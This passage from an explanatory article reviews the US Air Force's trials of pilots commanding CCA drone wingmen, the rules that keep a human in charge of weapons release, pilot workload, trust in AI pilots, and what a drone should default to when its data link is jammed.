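The US Air Force plans to have a human pilot give orders to its CCAs. In June 2026 it approved two types for production, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A. According to ExecutiveGov, the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in total. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that each costs roughly $28 million, about a third as much as an F-35A. It also reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software. Aircraft with different software may therefore respond differently to the same order from a pilot.

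The table summarises the main trials. The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics combat drone that stands in for a CCA.

| Trial | Who gave the orders | Orders described in public | Enemy or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20, October 2025 | F-22 pilot with a tablet | A specific mission profile | None described |
| MQ-20, February 2026 | F-22 pilot | Tactical manoeuvres, new waypoints, combat patrols, engaging threats | Simulated |
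| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Human operator | Engage a given target with an AIM-120 missile | Digital |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | F-22 pilot | "High-level directives" | Simulated combat tasks |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Human operator, under Air Force rules | Fire an AIM-120 | Digital |

The first trial took place over Nevada on 21 October 2025. General Atomics said it was part of a series of tests that the company funded itself (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). Lockheed Martin, which led the test, said the F-22 pilot commanded the drone to execute "a specific mission profile" (AviationPros, *Lockheed Martin Controls UAS Drone From Cockpit of Airborne F-22 Raptor*, 2025), which suggests that the team had prepared the plan in advance.

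The second trial, over California, involved a wider range of orders. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026) lists them and quotes the president of General Atomics, who said that the software followed the pilot's commands and also used onboard sensors to make independent decisions. Moving a waypoint or assigning a new patrol area does change the plan in flight, but it is an easy change, since ordinary autopilots have accepted new waypoints for decades and what counts as success stays the same.

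In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA for the first time. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and that the YFQ-44A's software interpreted and carried out the pilot's directives. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or whose software flew the aircraft.

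In a separate Lockheed Martin test, a human battle manager rode in a small jet and used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets. TWZ reports that the L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemies. Choosing a target is a bigger decision than moving a waypoint, and the AI pilots still had to work out the tactics.

The trials show that a pilot in one aircraft can choose a task and software in another can carry it out. Engineers could have built every publicly described order into the interface beforehand. The Air Force has not released enough detail about the October 2026 flight to tell whether it included an order the designers had not foreseen.

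Who gives the orders also matters, because an engineer who helped write the software knows which orders it handles well and may unintentionally avoid the others. According to Janes, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit has tasked the YFQ-44A directly on daily flights. The unit's airmen are more likely than the developers to try an order that nobody prepared for.

### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes every decision to release one. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence on their own "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true if the human approves the shot and the software handles the steps that follow.

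Anduril's account of the July test fits this reading. In the company's description, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), its software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The soundness of the operator's decision depended on the accuracy of the track. If software has labelled a friendly aircraft as an enemy because its IFF reply never arrived, an operator with only that label to go on may approve an attack on it.

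Neither American shot tested this, because the targets existed only as data and nobody could confuse them with anything else. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile in July was inert, which usually means it had no explosive warhead. The Air Force's chief of staff told Breaking Defense that the missile was tracking the target. Since there was no real aircraft to detect, this is little evidence that the missile's own radar would have found one.

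The YFQ-42A returned to flight in May after a crash and fired its missile in November. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling and its data link with the weapon. Turkey and Australia went further in December 2025, when their drones fired missiles at physical target drones. Those tests used real sensors, but the teams had still picked the target in advance.

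Approving a shot also takes time, and the situation can change before launch. If two aircraft are closing at 500 metres per second and the operator approves the shot 30 seconds ahead, they will be 15 kilometres closer when the missile is fired. The approval therefore has to include conditions, such as cancelling the shot if another aircraft comes near the target. White presumably meant conditions like these by "parameters".

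### Workload

A pilot who commands CCAs must also fly a fighter. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that a General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. The February 2026 trial replaced the tablet setup with software running on the F-22 and a different interface.

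The Air Force is more optimistic about how many drones one fighter can control. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that the number was higher than the service had thought, and that the drones could work with simpler autonomy. The number is classified. His evidence came from tests and simulations, and every F-22 trial described above involved a single drone.

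The number of drones matters most when orders change, because all of them may need new instructions at once. If a pilot takes ten seconds to give each order, the last of four drones receives its order after 40 seconds. At 250 metres per second, it will have flown 10 kilometres on its old order by then. A single command to the whole group would avoid the delay, but only if all the drones need the same order.

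Experiments with robot swarms give some support to the optimists. IEEE Spectrum reports that people commanding swarms of ground and air robots were overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly hard experiment that lasted several days. But they were not flying a fighter at the same time, and the average does not show when they were overloaded. Over an eight-hour day, 3% is about 14 minutes, which would be dangerous if it came during an attack.

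### Trust

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme studied whether pilots would trust an AI pilot to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. According to DARPA, test pilots flew two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa with sensors that recorded their physical reactions. The Test Pilot School then held a simulator event in January 2023 and planned further trust flights in the X-62A.

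*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment, partly funded by the programme, in which pilots did combat-related tasks in a real aircraft while it manoeuvred, supposedly under AI control. The AI pilot was simulated. The experiment recorded where the pilots looked and how they held their heads, and compared flights with and without a system that helped them divide their attention between the AI pilot and their other work. With the system, the pilots did their tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the AI pilot more.

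More trust is an improvement only if the AI pilot deserves it. PsyPost describes a study of how one unreliable drone can lower a pilot's trust in a whole group of drones. Experienced fighter pilots could tell which drones were reliable, so they did not have to distrust them all. That is encouraging, but it concerns faults that pilots can observe. Someone who has watched an AI pilot win 50 dogfights has good reason to trust it in the next one, but little reason to trust it to escort a transport.

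### When the commander is out of reach

The case for relying on a human commander is that the commander handles the hardest part of the problem, understanding why the transport matters and weighing it against a kill, while the AI pilot only has to carry out a task it has trained for. In the example, one button press raises the average score from −1.00 to −0.05. The trials suggest this arrangement is feasible for beyond-visual-range combat with a working data link, at least for orders on the menu.

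The link may not work, though, if an enemy jams it or the F-22's pilot chooses not to transmit. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that the F-22 has very strict limits on its radio emissions to keep it hard to detect, which have made it difficult to communicate even with other crewed aircraft.

The AI pilot then needs a default. In the example, it could continue the chase that it had orders for, or go back to the transport in case the orders have changed. Returning gives up 0.45 if the orders are still the same. Continuing gives up 0.95 if they have changed. If *p* is the chance that they have changed, returning is the better default when

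0.95 × *p* > 0.45 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 32%. Commanders would have to estimate *p* and choose the default before take-off, when they know least about how the mission will develop. The weapons rule at least gives a clear answer about firing, because a CCA that cannot reach its operator has no permission to shoot. The price is that an enemy who jams the link also disarms the aircraft.

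Dogfights leave too little time for a human to approve each shot, even with a perfect link. Falco, for example, won most of its simulated fights within seconds of the first pass. A pilot could instead approve shots in advance, such as shots at any hostile aircraft inside a set area for the next two minutes. If the link then drops and a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder flies into that area, the pilot can't withdraw the approval.
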